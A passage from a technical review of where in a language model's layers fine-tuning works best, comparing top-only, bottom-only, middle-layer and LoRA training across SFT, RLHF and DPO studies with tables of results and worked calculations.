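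Evidence from instruction data supports this view less clearly. When Zuo and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on four instruction datasets, the three layers nearest the input were among the most important every time. In the RL study, which included models from the same family, layers near the input contributed little. The measurements differ, because Zuo and colleagues trained all the layers together and then measured which ones the finished model relied on. Still, layers near the input may matter more for learning to follow instructions than for improving at mathematics.

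Pan and colleagues' fixed-layer runs also limit how much instruction tuning can depend on the centre. Three random pairs of layers in LLaMA-2-7B, each trained with the embedding and output matrices, recovered at least 90 percent of the gain from full tuning. The band from 40 to 60 percent of the depth contains about six of that model's 32 layers. A random pair includes at least one of them with probability

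$$1 - \frac{26}{32}\times\frac{25}{31} = 0.34$$

and all three pairs would do so only about 4 percent of the time. At least one pair therefore probably had no layer from the centre and still came close to full tuning on MT-Bench.

Freezing the middle layers and training both ends would be a stricter test of whether the middle is necessary. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes freezing experiments of this kind in vision-language models trained with RL. The gains depended on layers from the middle towards the output.

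## The view that the bottom or the top layers decide

The studies that favour the middle layers found that training either end of the network works poorly. Older practice and one newer experiment conflict with that finding. For years developers trained only the layers nearest the output, and some of the first large chat systems learned from human preferences that way. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used DPO on single layers and found that training the layer nearest the input gave most of the benefit of full tuning, while training the layer nearest the output gave very little.

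### Top-only training before chat models

Training only the top layers was a common shortcut when developers mostly used language models as classifiers. BERT and its successor RoBERTa turn a text into a set of numbers, and developers add a small output layer that converts these into a label, such as "positive" or "negative". Earlier work had found that the last few layers change most during this training. Many researchers concluded that the lower layers hold general knowledge of language that new tasks can use unchanged.

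In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) measured how many of the top layers need training. They froze the embeddings and a block of bottom layers, trained everything above, and enlarged the frozen block from half of the network to all of it. The table gives some of their results for 12-layer BERT, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Output layers only | Top 3 layers too | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
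| Sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 84.9 | 90.8 | 92.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 56.4 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 74.5 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 29.4 | 47.5 | 58.3 |

Training the output layers alone kept 64 percent of the quality of full tuning, averaged over models and tasks. BERT needed its top 3 layers to reach 90 percent on every task except CoLA, and RoBERTa needed its top 5. The 24-layer versions needed 6 and 7, respectively. Training half of the layers brought every model close to full tuning. On SST-2, the 24-layer models did slightly better with 12 to 16 layers frozen than with none.

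These percentages are fractions of the final score, which differ from recovered shares because a classifier that guesses at random doesn't score zero. MNLI has three possible labels, so guessing gets about a third right. Measured from there, the output layers recovered

$$\frac{56.4-33.3}{84.2-33.3} = 0.45$$

of the gain on MNLI, although they kept 67 percent of the score. Adding the top three layers raised the share to 0.96. A quarter of the network was therefore nearly enough for this task by either measure.

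Lee and colleagues never trained the bottom or middle layers of BERT alone, so their results show that training the top layers can be sufficient, but not that it works better than training the others. Classification is also an easy case for top-only training, because the model has to learn which label goes with features it mostly computes already, and it produces one label instead of a long answer.

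### Frozen lower layers in early RLHF

Developers carried the habit of freezing the bottom layers over to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), mainly to save memory. RLHF keeps several large models in memory at once: the policy, which is the model being trained; a frozen reference copy, which is used to penalize the policy for drifting; one or more reward models; and often a value model, which predicts the reward to make training less noisy. If these all start from the same pretrained model and training doesn't change the bottom layers, they can share one copy of those layers.

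Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs up its answers with quotations. To save memory, they froze the bottom 48 of its 80 layers during RL and trained only the top 32. They otherwise followed the set-up of an earlier DeepMind project, which had frozen 80 percent of the layers. In the SFT stage before RL, they froze only the embeddings.

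Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, went further. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the developers trained only the top 16 layers, both in the policy and in the reward models. RL training used five models on one shared trunk: the policy, the reference model and three reward models. If each has its own 16 top layers, the memory has to hold

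$$64 + 5 \times 16 = 144$$

layers, compared with 400 for five separate models. The developers called this arrangement a hydra, after the monster with many heads on one body.

The open-source library trlX made the same design available to other groups. In trlX's *Configs*, the num_layers_unfrozen setting determines how many layers to train, and the default of −1 trains all of them. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, tested this setting on models with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters, using a simple task that rewarded text for its sentiment. At every size, they could freeze about half of the layers and still reach the highest reward. In the larger models, this saved nearly half of the memory.

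Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward, and lowered it more in larger models. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that larger models learn most complex features in their middle layers and make only small adjustments in later ones. A simpler explanation is that two layers are a smaller part of a larger model. They make up a sixth of a 12-layer network, but less than a twentieth of the 20-billion-parameter model, which has 44 layers.

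The three projects trained quite different fractions of their networks.

| Project | Layers trained in RL | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Top 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Sparrow | Top 16 of 80 | 20% |
| trlX, sentiment | About half | 50% |
| trlX, summaries (6.9 billion parameters) | 8 of 32 | 25% |

GopherCite, trlX and Sparrow all improved their models. Training GopherCite with RL raised the share of first answers that raters found both plausible and well supported from 50.4 to 60.9 percent on one set of questions and from 36.4 to 46.3 percent on another. Each set had only about 120 questions, so either gain alone could be partly luck. For the summaries, human judges preferred trlX's RL models to the SFT models more than 70 percent of the time at the two largest sizes. Raters also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the same pretrained model when it was only prompted, and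 Sparrow broke a set of rules less often when the reward also covered those rules.

The top fifth to half of a network can therefore learn a good deal from human preferences. But only the sentiment experiment included full tuning for comparison, and none of the projects tried training the bottom instead. They chose the top for engineering reasons. Models can share the computation in a block of frozen layers only if everything below the block is identical across the models, and freezing the bottom layers also lets the backward pass stop early.

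Havrilla and colleagues also report that, on harder tasks, freezing layers made training more stable by keeping the policy closer to its starting model, and sometimes led to a higher reward than full tuning. Pan and colleagues explain LISA's lead over full tuning similarly, so restricting training may help whether the trained layers are at the top or elsewhere.

### DPO at one end or the other

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared training the bottom layers with training the top layers. They first tuned pretrained Llama models on UltraChat, a collection of multi-turn conversations. Then they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, training only the bottom one or three layers or only the top one or three. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report the same experiment for Llama-3.1-8B, which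 has 32 layers. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by another language model.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06 | 2.79 | 3.60 |
| Top layer | 4.03 | 4.87 | 8.20 |
| Top three | 4.05 | 4.96 | 10.40 |
| Bottom layer | 14.94 | 13.93 | 24.80 |
| Bottom three | 16.38 | 15.51 | 25.30 |
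| All 32 | 20.16 | 15.02 | 26.20 |

On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the recovered shares for the bottom layer and the top layer are

$$\frac{14.94-3.06}{20.16-3.06} = 0.69, \qquad \frac{4.03-3.06}{20.16-3.06} = 0.06$$

and on Arena-Hard they are

$$\frac{24.80-3.60}{26.20-3.60} = 0.94, \qquad \frac{8.20-3.60}{26.20-3.60} = 0.20$$

Tuning only the bottom layer scores much higher than tuning only the top layer on both benchmarks, and chance can't explain a gap of this size. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so the standard error of each score in the table is at most about two points. Layer size can't explain the gap either, because the two layers are the same size. The gap between the bottom layer and full tuning is less certain, because the single-layer runs used ten times the learning rate of full DPO and the results are sensitive to the learning rate.

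The shares differ between the benchmarks mostly because of answer length. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, and the length-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Without this correction, the AlpacaEval 2 shares are 0.91 for the bottom layer and 0.17 for the top, close to those on Arena-Hard. The correction raised the fully tuned model's score by 5.1 points and the bottom-layer model's by only 1.0, and it lowered the top-layer model's by 0.8. Full DPO probably produced shorter answers that won for other reasons, while more of the single-layer models' wins came from length. If so, 0.69 is the better estimate of how much of the quality improvement the bottom layer recovered.

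The results for Llama-3.2-3B were similar. Training only its bottom layer recovered 0.77 of the length-controlled gain and 0.81 of the gain on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.08 and 0.21 for its top layer. Training three top layers instead of one lowered the length-controlled score to 1.85, below the SFT model's 2.83.

Training only the top layers lowered the model's score on MT-Bench. The SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.99 on the opening questions and 6.43 on the follow-ups. The model scored 5.67 after DPO on the top layer and 6.32 after DPO on the top three, while either choice of bottom layers gave about 7.4. The top layers did learn something from the preference pairs, but it made the model a worse assistant by this measure.

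These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning mostly adjusts wording and that the top layers control wording. They also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, who trained single layers with RL and found that layers near the input contributed little. The tasks may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues mainly rewarded correct solutions and Zhu and colleagues rewarded answers that people would like. But Zhu and colleagues did not train any middle layers, and one of those might have recovered even more than the bottom layer. Their experiment is therefore evidence against the view that the top layers decide, but it does not show that the bottom is the best place to train.

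The early RLHF projects trained a much larger share of their models' top layers than Zhu and colleagues did. Three layers are 9 percent of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Sparrow's developers trained 20 percent of its layers and trlX needed about half to reach the highest reward. Training only the top one or three layers failed, which also matches what Havrilla and colleagues saw when they froze all but two. Training more top layers may eventually close the gap, but the improvement from one to three was small. The recovered share rose from 0.20 to 0.30 on Arena-Hard and stayed at 0.06 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

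### A new layer beneath the old ones

Since training the bottom worked so well, Zhu and colleagues also tried leaving the original network untouched and adding a new layer beneath it. They call this a layer adapter and build it in three steps:

1. Copy the model's bottom layer and place the copy between the embedding matrix and the original bottom layer.
2. Set the last weight matrix in the copy's attention part to zero, and do the same in its feed-forward part.
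3. Freeze everything else and train the copy with DPO.

A layer adds its result to the hidden state, so a layer whose two parts both output zero leaves the state unchanged. Training therefore starts from exactly the SFT model, as with LoRA.

The adapter matched full DPO on both benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four models and got these results for the SFT model, full DPO and the adapter.

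| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Share | Arena-Hard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.83 / 11.44 / 11.53 | 1.01 | 2.00 / 11.60 / 11.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.06 / 20.16 / 20.45 | 1.02 | 3.60 / 26.20 / 24.40 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.55 / 8.38 / 9.13 | 1.13 | 2.80 / 15.60 / 14.80 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.42 / 25.20 / 25.74 | 1.03 | 8.30 / 45.50 / 45.10 | 0.99 |

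The adapter scored lower than full DPO on MT-Bench's follow-up questions in all four models, so it doesn't match full DPO on every benchmark.

Most of the adapter's advantage over the plain bottom layer seems to come from better settings. Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and DPO's drift setting $\beta$ before comparing the adapter with full DPO. With the settings used in the layer comparison, the adapter on Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.66 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 25.40 on Arena-Hard, while training the existing bottom layer gave 14.94 and 24.80. The new layer was somewhat better than the existing one on AlpacaEval 2 and about equal on Arena-Hard.

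The adapter's starting weights mattered more. When Zhu and colleagues started the adapter in Qwen2.5-7B from random weights instead of a neutral copy, the model's Arena-Hard score fell from 45.1 to 36.1. Stacking two or three adapters on Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly lower win rates than using one.

The adapter in Qwen2.5-7B has 222 million parameters, and rank-128 LoRA in every layer has 308 million. LoRA scored 24.97 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 42.5 on Arena-Hard, both slightly below the adapter's scores. Here, changing the model in one place at the bottom worked at least as well as making limited changes in every layer.

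Because the original network stays intact, the adapter also gives users a way to set the strength of the tuning after training. The model processes each text twice, once with the adapter and once without, and mixes the two sets of token scores:

$$\pi(\cdot) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\mathrm{adapter}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the scores that the output matrix assigns to every token. At $\lambda = 0$ the result is the SFT model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the tuned one. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.6 at $\lambda = 0$ to 14.0 at 0.5, 24.4 at 1 and 34.3 at 2, compared with 26.2 for full DPO. But generating text this way requires two passes through the network and twice as much memory for stored attention states.

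### What a top layer can change

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the adapter moves the input embeddings from an "unaligned" space into an "aligned" one, and that the frozen layers then turn them into better answers. As evidence, they plot the embeddings before and after the adapter. The plot shows that the embeddings move, but not why the move helps. The structure of a transformer offers a more general explanation.

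In a network with $n$ layers, the final state is the embedding plus everything the layers add to it. Suppose that training changes only the top layer, from $c_n$ to $c_n'$. The final state then changes by

$$\Delta x_{n+1} = c_n'(x_n) - c_n(x_n)$$

The input $x_n$ is the same as before. The top layer can process it differently and attend to the states of earlier tokens, but frozen layers produce both $x_n$ and those states. The top layer can therefore strengthen, suppress or recombine the features that those layers have computed, but it can't make them compute a missing feature.

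Now suppose that training changes only the bottom layer, so that its output shifts by $\delta$. The final state changes by

$$\Delta x_{n+1} = \delta + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\big[c_i(x_i + \delta_i) - c_i(x_i)\big]$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total shift by the time the state reaches layer $i$. Every term in the sum can be different from zero, although the weights of those layers are frozen. A small shift at the bottom might, for instance, make the word "briefly" in a prompt stand out more, and thirty-one frozen layers would then process the whole request differently.

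The limit on the top layer is less strict when a model writes a long answer. The model feeds each new token back into the bottom layer, so a top layer that changes only the first few words still influences everything that follows. If it makes an answer open with an apology, the frozen layers will tend to continue with a refusal. Training only the top layer can therefore change behaviour considerably if a small change in wording is enough to change the rest of the answer.

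The bottom layer is also limited because it has only one round of attention to relate the tokens to one another, which isn't enough to assess whether an answer is going well. It can only steer the layers above, much as a carefully worded prompt would, so those layers must already be able to produce the better answer. They probably could in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because DPO started from a model that SFT had already trained to hold a conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the bottom layer could do as much for a pretrained model with no SFT.

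These limits could also explain why the middle layers do well. A layer halfway up receives features that reflect the whole text, and half of the network is still above it to act on any change. Sparrow's lowest trained layer had a similar advantage over a single trained top layer, because the 15 layers above it were also trained and could learn to use its new features.

### Matching the depth to the change

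The idea that the best layers to train depend on what has to change predates these experiments. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Yoonho Lee, Annie Chen and colleagues adapted image classifiers to new conditions by training one block of layers at a time. Training the first layers worked best when the new images were blurred or noisy, the middle layers when the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, and the last layers when the relation between features and labels had changed. Training the right block often matched or beat full tuning.

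They reasoned that training on a small dataset can erase useful knowledge, so it is safest to change only the part of the network that no longer fits the data. For a blurred picture of a dog, the layers near the input need to change, but once those layers compensate for the blur, the rest of the classifier can work as before.

This account fits the results for BERT. A new classification task mostly requires a new connection between existing features and labels, which the model can learn by training the top layers. The account fits preference tuning less well. UltraFeedback changes which answers the model should prefer, which looks like a change at the output, and its inputs aren't damaged or unfamiliar to the model. Yet Zhu and colleagues got their best results by training the bottom layers.

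One possible reason is that an image classifier processes its input once and chooses from a short list of labels, while "a better answer" isn't a label that a top layer can attach to existing features. It depends on how the model interprets the request, which a change to the bottom layers can affect. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by running DPO on a single layer at every depth with several kinds of preference data, such as pairs that differ only in tone or only in correctness.

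### Training the output matrix first

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proposes starting RL at the output end of the model. The method, called classifier-first reinforcement learning (CF-RL), first trains only the output matrix, which the paper calls the classifier, with all the layers frozen. Ordinary RL then trains the whole model.

The argument concerns how a training step on one text changes the model's predictions for another. To a good approximation, the effect depends on a measure of similarity between the two texts, which has two parts:

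$$\mathcal{K} = \langle \phi, \phi' \rangle\, I + W J J'^{\top} W^{\top}$$

Here $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the final states for the two texts, $W$ is the output matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. $J$ and $J'$ describe how each final state responds to changes in the weights below the output matrix. The term with $\langle \phi, \phi' \rangle$ comes from updating $W$, and the term with $J$ comes from updating those lower weights.

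When only $W$ is updated, rewarding a token in one text raises the log-probability of that token more than any other in every text where $\langle \phi, \phi' \rangle$ is positive, whether or not the token suits the context. Tomihari found that the final states of different texts point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 would mean the same direction. Learning that depends on context has to come from the other part. Since $W$ appears there too, Tomihari argues that improving $W$ early makes the later updates to the layers more effective. In ordinary RL, the output matrix also completed its total change sooner than any other part of the network.

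Tomihari tested CF-RL on Pythia-2.8B, using SFT on a set of instructions and then GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model scoring the answers. The first stage of CF-RL, which trained only the output matrix, barely raised the reward. In the first round of full training after that, the reward rose sharply and overtook that of standard RL. Part of the lead may reflect extra training, because CF-RL had by then gone through one more stage than standard RL, although that stage achieved little on its own.

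The reason for the faster start is not fully clear. A similar two-stage method for supervised training works by keeping the model's features from changing too much, but CF-RL changed them about as much as standard RL did. The methods did differ in the output matrix, where standard RL made its largest changes to ordinary words such as "bringing" and "Several", and the classifier-first stage made its largest changes to tokens that mark structure, such as line breaks and the end of a text.

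CF-RL is therefore evidence against the view that training the output end is enough. Freezing the layers leaves only the blunt part of the update, so the small gain in reward is what the theory predicts. Pan and colleagues' fixed-layer runs left open how much the embedding and output matrices contributed. If the output matrix does as little in SFT as it did in Tomihari's RL experiment, the results of those runs came mostly from the two randomly chosen layers, the embedding matrix, or both.

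## Is it the position of the layers or the capacity and step size?

Zhu and colleagues compared the bottom layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the top one, using the same number of parameters and the same learning rate for both. Few comparisons of depth are this well controlled. Training three-fifths of a network instead of one-fifth triples the number of trainable parameters and often changes which learning rate works best. Layers of equal size can also receive gradients of very different sizes. Any of these differences can raise or lower a score, and the change is easily mistaken for an effect of depth.

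### What differs between LISA and full tuning

LISA outperforms full tuning on LLaMA-2-7B, but the two methods differ in several ways at once. At any moment, LISA trains about 667 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters. Its learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times full tuning's 5 × 10⁻⁶. It also keeps changing which layers it trains, so each layer is updated in only a few of the steps.

Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives an approximate limit on how far each method can move a weight. This is because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Pan and colleagues used 122 steps. LISA trains two of 32 layers at a time, so each layer trains for 7.6 of those steps on average.

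| Weights | Steps | Learning rate | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer in full tuning | 122 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0006 |
| An average layer in LISA | 7.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0004 |
| The two layers in the fixed-layer runs | 122 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 |
| Embedding and output matrices in LISA | 122 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 |

The limits assume a constant learning rate. On average, a layer can move less under LISA than under full tuning, but the two layers in the fixed-layer runs can move ten times as far. To come as close to full tuning as they did, the fixed-layer runs may have had to change those two layers much more than training all 32 would.

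### Moving a fixed number of parameters through the network

In the 2026 revision of their study, Chen and colleagues ran the most careful test of depth with a fixed number of parameters. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) on 10,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They added LoRA only to the four attention matrices in each chosen layer.

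For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, each unit of LoRA rank adds $d + k$ trainable parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, the query and output matrices of a layer are 3,584 × 3,584, and the key and value matrices are 512 × 3,584. One unit of rank in all four therefore costs

$$2\,(3{,}584 + 3{,}584) + 2\,(3{,}584 + 512) = 22{,}528$$

parameters. The cost is the same in every layer, so two conditions have a matched budget if their ranks add up to the same total. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 in the nine layers of the middle third. For comparison, they spread the same total over all 28 layers, with rank 5 in 24 of them and rank 6 in the other four:

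$$9 \times 16 = 144 = 24 \times 5 + 4 \times 6$$

Both conditions train 144 × 22,528 parameters, or 3.24 million. In Llama, rank 16 in eleven layers matches rank 5 in sixteen layers and rank 6 in the other sixteen, since the ranks add up to 176 in both cases. Rank 16 in every layer trains about three times as many parameters in either model.

Every condition used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one pass through the data and three random seeds. Chen and colleagues kept $\alpha/r$, the factor that scales the LoRA update, at 2 for every rank. They measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts, where an untuned model scores log 2, or 0.6931.

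### Where the loss fell most

To find the best depth, Chen and colleagues trained windows of nine neighbouring layers in Qwen and eleven in Llama, at positions from the bottom of the network to the top. All the windows in a model have the same number of parameters. The table gives the average loss over three seeds.

| Depth in Qwen2.5-7B | Loss | Depth in Llama-3.1-8B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–32% | 0.6919 | 0–34% | 0.6699 |
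| 11–43% | 0.6894 | 9–44% | 0.6584 |
| 21–54% | 0.6846 | 19–53% | 0.6559 |
| 32–64% | 0.6799 | 28–63% | 0.6582 |
| 36–68% | 0.6769 | 34–69% | 0.6627 |
| 46–79% | 0.6753 | 44–78% | 0.6725 |
| 57–89% | 0.6811 | 53–88% | 0.6822 |
| 68–100% | 0.6854 | 66–100% | 0.6817 |

The best and worst windows differed in loss by 0.017 in Qwen and 0.026 in Llama, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.0016. Depth therefore affected the loss, and the number of parameters can't explain the difference.

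However, the best depth differed between the two models. Qwen's best window was mostly above the centre and Llama's mostly below it, and they overlapped only between 46 and 53 percent of the depth. The models differed even more at the ends. Training the bottom third of Qwen achieved almost nothing, whereas training the bottom third of Llama worked better than training any of its three highest windows. The middle third is a reasonable choice for both models, though each has a better window.

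Chen and colleagues also chose windows in a way that favours the centre. In each model, they treated three windows as about equally good, then selected the one nearest the middle third. They selected the middle third in Qwen and the window from 28 to 63 percent in Llama. The selected windows are therefore weaker evidence for the middle than the full set of losses is.

### The middle third against an even spread

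The matched-budget comparison shows whether it is better to concentrate LoRA in the middle layers or spread it thinly across the layers. The recovered share here is calculated from the loss with the usual formula, using log 2 as the starting score.

| Where LoRA goes | Qwen: parameters | Loss | Share | Llama: parameters | Loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, rank 5 or 6 | 3.2 million | 0.6856 | 0.40 | 4.7 million | 0.6684 | 0.64 |
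| Middle third, rank 16 | 3.2 million | 0.6769 | 0.85 | 4.7 million | 0.6627 | 0.79 |
| Every layer, rank 16 | 10.1 million | 0.6742 | 1 | 13.6 million | 0.6546 | 1 |

At a matched budget, the middle third had a lower loss than the even spread, by 0.0086 in Qwen and 0.0057 in Llama. The 95 percent intervals exclude zero in both models, though only just in Llama (0.0006 to 0.0109). Concentrating the parameters helped only in the middle third. The even spread did about as well as the top window in Qwen and the bottom window in Llama, and clearly better than the window at the opposite end of each model.

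Using rank 16 in every layer, which takes three times as many parameters as the selected windows, gave a slightly lower loss, by 0.0028 in Qwen and 0.0036 in Llama. Both intervals include zero, but with three seeds they are wide, so this doesn't show that the window matches full tuning. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training every layer was clearly better than training the middle third, by 0.0072. In Qwen2.5-14B the difference was 0.0014, again too small to distinguish from zero.

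These differences in loss correspond to few preference pairs. Training the middle third of Qwen raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one in 58.2 percent of the 300 held-out pairs, against 56.1 percent for the even spread, a difference of about six pairs. In Llama the difference was fewer than two pairs.

Depth had a larger effect on memory use and training time. Training the middle third of Qwen's layers needed 59.7 gigabytes of memory and 1.32 seconds per step. Training an even spread of layers needed 77.3 gigabytes and 1.62 seconds, about the same as training every layer at rank 16. The saving comes from the backward pass, which can stop early only when the bottom layers are frozen.

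### Whether a lower loss meant better answers

The middle third's lower loss didn't reliably lead to better answers. When judge models compared Llama's answers under the two matched conditions, they preferred those from the even spread to those from the middle third.

On AlpacaEval 2, tuning the middle third of Llama's layers gave a length-controlled win rate of 4.59 percent, compared with 3.52 for the even spread, 3.44 for the untuned model and 4.99 for rank 16 in every layer. But the raw win rates for the middle third and the even spread, 7.59 and 6.03 percent, have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Qwen's length-controlled score was exactly 50.00, with a standard error of zero, in three of the four conditions, which looks like a fault in the length correction. Its raw scores were all between 51.8 and 54.2 percent, with standard errors of 1.7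 points.

IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, showed no clear difference between the conditions either. Chen and colleagues made seven comparisons between conditions, each on four scores. Of the 28 intervals, one excluded zero, and chance alone would produce one or two.

For each model, three human annotators also compared answers to 120 prompts, without knowing which came from tuning the selected window and which from tuning every layer at rank 16.

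| Model | Preferred the window | No preference | Preferred every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114 | 100 | 146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 | 69 | 158 |

For both models, the annotators tended to prefer answers from the version with every layer trained, but the difference was within the margin of error. They read Chinese translations of English answers, and the translation may have hidden differences in style. They also didn't compare the middle third with the even spread, so there is no human evidence on the matched-budget result.

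The results are mixed partly because a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee better answers. In exploratory runs on another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, Chen and colleagues had a judge rate Qwen's answers. Training the middle third lowered the training loss to 0.6689, but the answers scored 2.88, below the untuned model's 3.07. Training the top third left the loss almost unchanged, at 0.6929, and the answers scored 3.05. On that dataset, the training that changed the model least also lowered its score least. The loss shows which layers can most easily learn to fit the preference pairs, but training those layers may not improve the answers most.

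### The earlier version that favoured the top

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the October 2025 version of their study. They used DPO with LoRA to train the bottom, middle or top third of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. DeepSeek-R1 then judged each model's answers against those of a model with LoRA in every layer. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate.

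| Third trained | Grammar and fluency | Coherence and logic | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Top | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

The top third came first on all three measures. But in the revised version, the top window recovered only 0.41 of the improvement in loss in Qwen and 0.30 in Llama.

The grammar results suggest a problem with the judging. The model with LoRA in every layer beat the untuned model by 0.62, and the models with LoRA in any one third of the layers beat the every-layer model by almost as much. Training a third of the layers would more plausibly give a result between the untuned and fully tuned models. A judge that tends to favour the first answer it reads could produce this pattern. In the revised version, the judges see each pair in both orders.

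Chen and colleagues also found that the software in their older runs had split text into tokens inconsistently where the prompt ended and the answer began, and they excluded all the affected models from the main results. The revision uses different models, repeats the training with three seeds and adds the matched-budget condition. It also compares depths mainly by loss, while the first version relied on a judge. With so many changes, it's unclear which of them reversed the conclusion.

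### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Every condition in the revised study used the same learning rate, which is simple but may suit one set of layers better than another. Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the learning rate can matter. They ran DPO at two rates and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 5.42.

| Method | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
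|---|---|---|
| Full tuning of all weights | 25.20 | 12.05 |
| New layer at the bottom | 17.53 | 20.66 |
| LoRA in every layer, rank 8 | 4.33 | 22.04 |
| LoRA in every layer, rank 128 | 6.29 | 21.50 |

At the lower rate, full tuning won by a wide margin and LoRA was close to useless. At the higher rate, full tuning came last. If both methods use the lower rate, rank-8 LoRA recovers −0.06 of full tuning's gain. If both use the higher rate, the share is

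$$\frac{22.04 - 5.42}{12.05 - 5.42} = 2.51$$

It is 0.84 when each method uses its better learning rate. So the learning rate alone determines whether LoRA looks useless, far superior or slightly inferior. Too high a rate hurts LoRA as well. Its win rate fell to 12.26 at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

The number of parameters made much less difference. Rank 128 trains 16 times as many parameters as rank 8, but with the best settings for each, it raised the win rate only from 22.04 to 24.97 and the Arena-Hard score from 41.5 to 42.5.

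Pan and colleagues found a similar interaction between the learning rate and the number of layers that LISA trains at a time. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K at four learning rates and got these accuracies, in percent.

| Learning rate | 2 layers at a time | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | **15.77** | 11.29 | 13.32 | 15.42 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.32 | 11.34 | 14.39 | 15.92 |
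| 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.21 | **15.87** | **16.30** | 15.78 |
| 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.01 | 15.27 | 15.32 | **16.57** |

The best learning rate fell as the number of layers rose. Training two layers worked better than training sixteen at the highest rate but worse at the lowest, so a comparison at a single rate would depend on which rate was chosen. With the best rate for each number of layers, the scores ranged from 15.77 to 16.57. The standard error of each score is about one point, so training sixteen layers instead of two gave no clear benefit.

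The learning rate may also have affected Zhu and colleagues' comparison of the bottom and top layers, which used a single rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Training the top layer lowered the model's MT-Bench score, possibly because the rate was too high for that layer. A lower rate might therefore narrow the 11-point gap between the two layers on AlpacaEval 2. A tenfold change in rate moved the score by only 3 points for the new bottom layer in Qwen, but by as much as 18 for LoRA. The gap is large enough that the bottom layer probably has a real advantage, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

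The two studies also got different results from training the bottom of Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues recovered 0.07 of the gain in loss by training the bottom nine layers with LoRA, while Zhu and colleagues matched full DPO by training one new layer there. That layer has 222 million trainable parameters, almost 70 times as many as Chen and colleagues' LoRA, and includes feed-forward matrices, which Chen and colleagues left frozen. Zhu and colleagues also started from a model they had first tuned on conversations. The bottom can therefore be a good place to train, at least with enough capacity and a suitable starting model. Chen and colleagues' result shows only that a small LoRA in the attention matrices learned little there at the learning rate they used.

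### Gradient size as an explanation for the middle

A similar argument may explain why the middle did well at a matched budget. At Adam's first step, each trainable number moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, however large its gradient is. The expected change in the loss is therefore the learning rate times the sum of the gradients' sizes. Each unit of rank adds another set of trainable numbers, so to a first approximation

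$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\,\eta \sum_{l} r_l\, g_l$$

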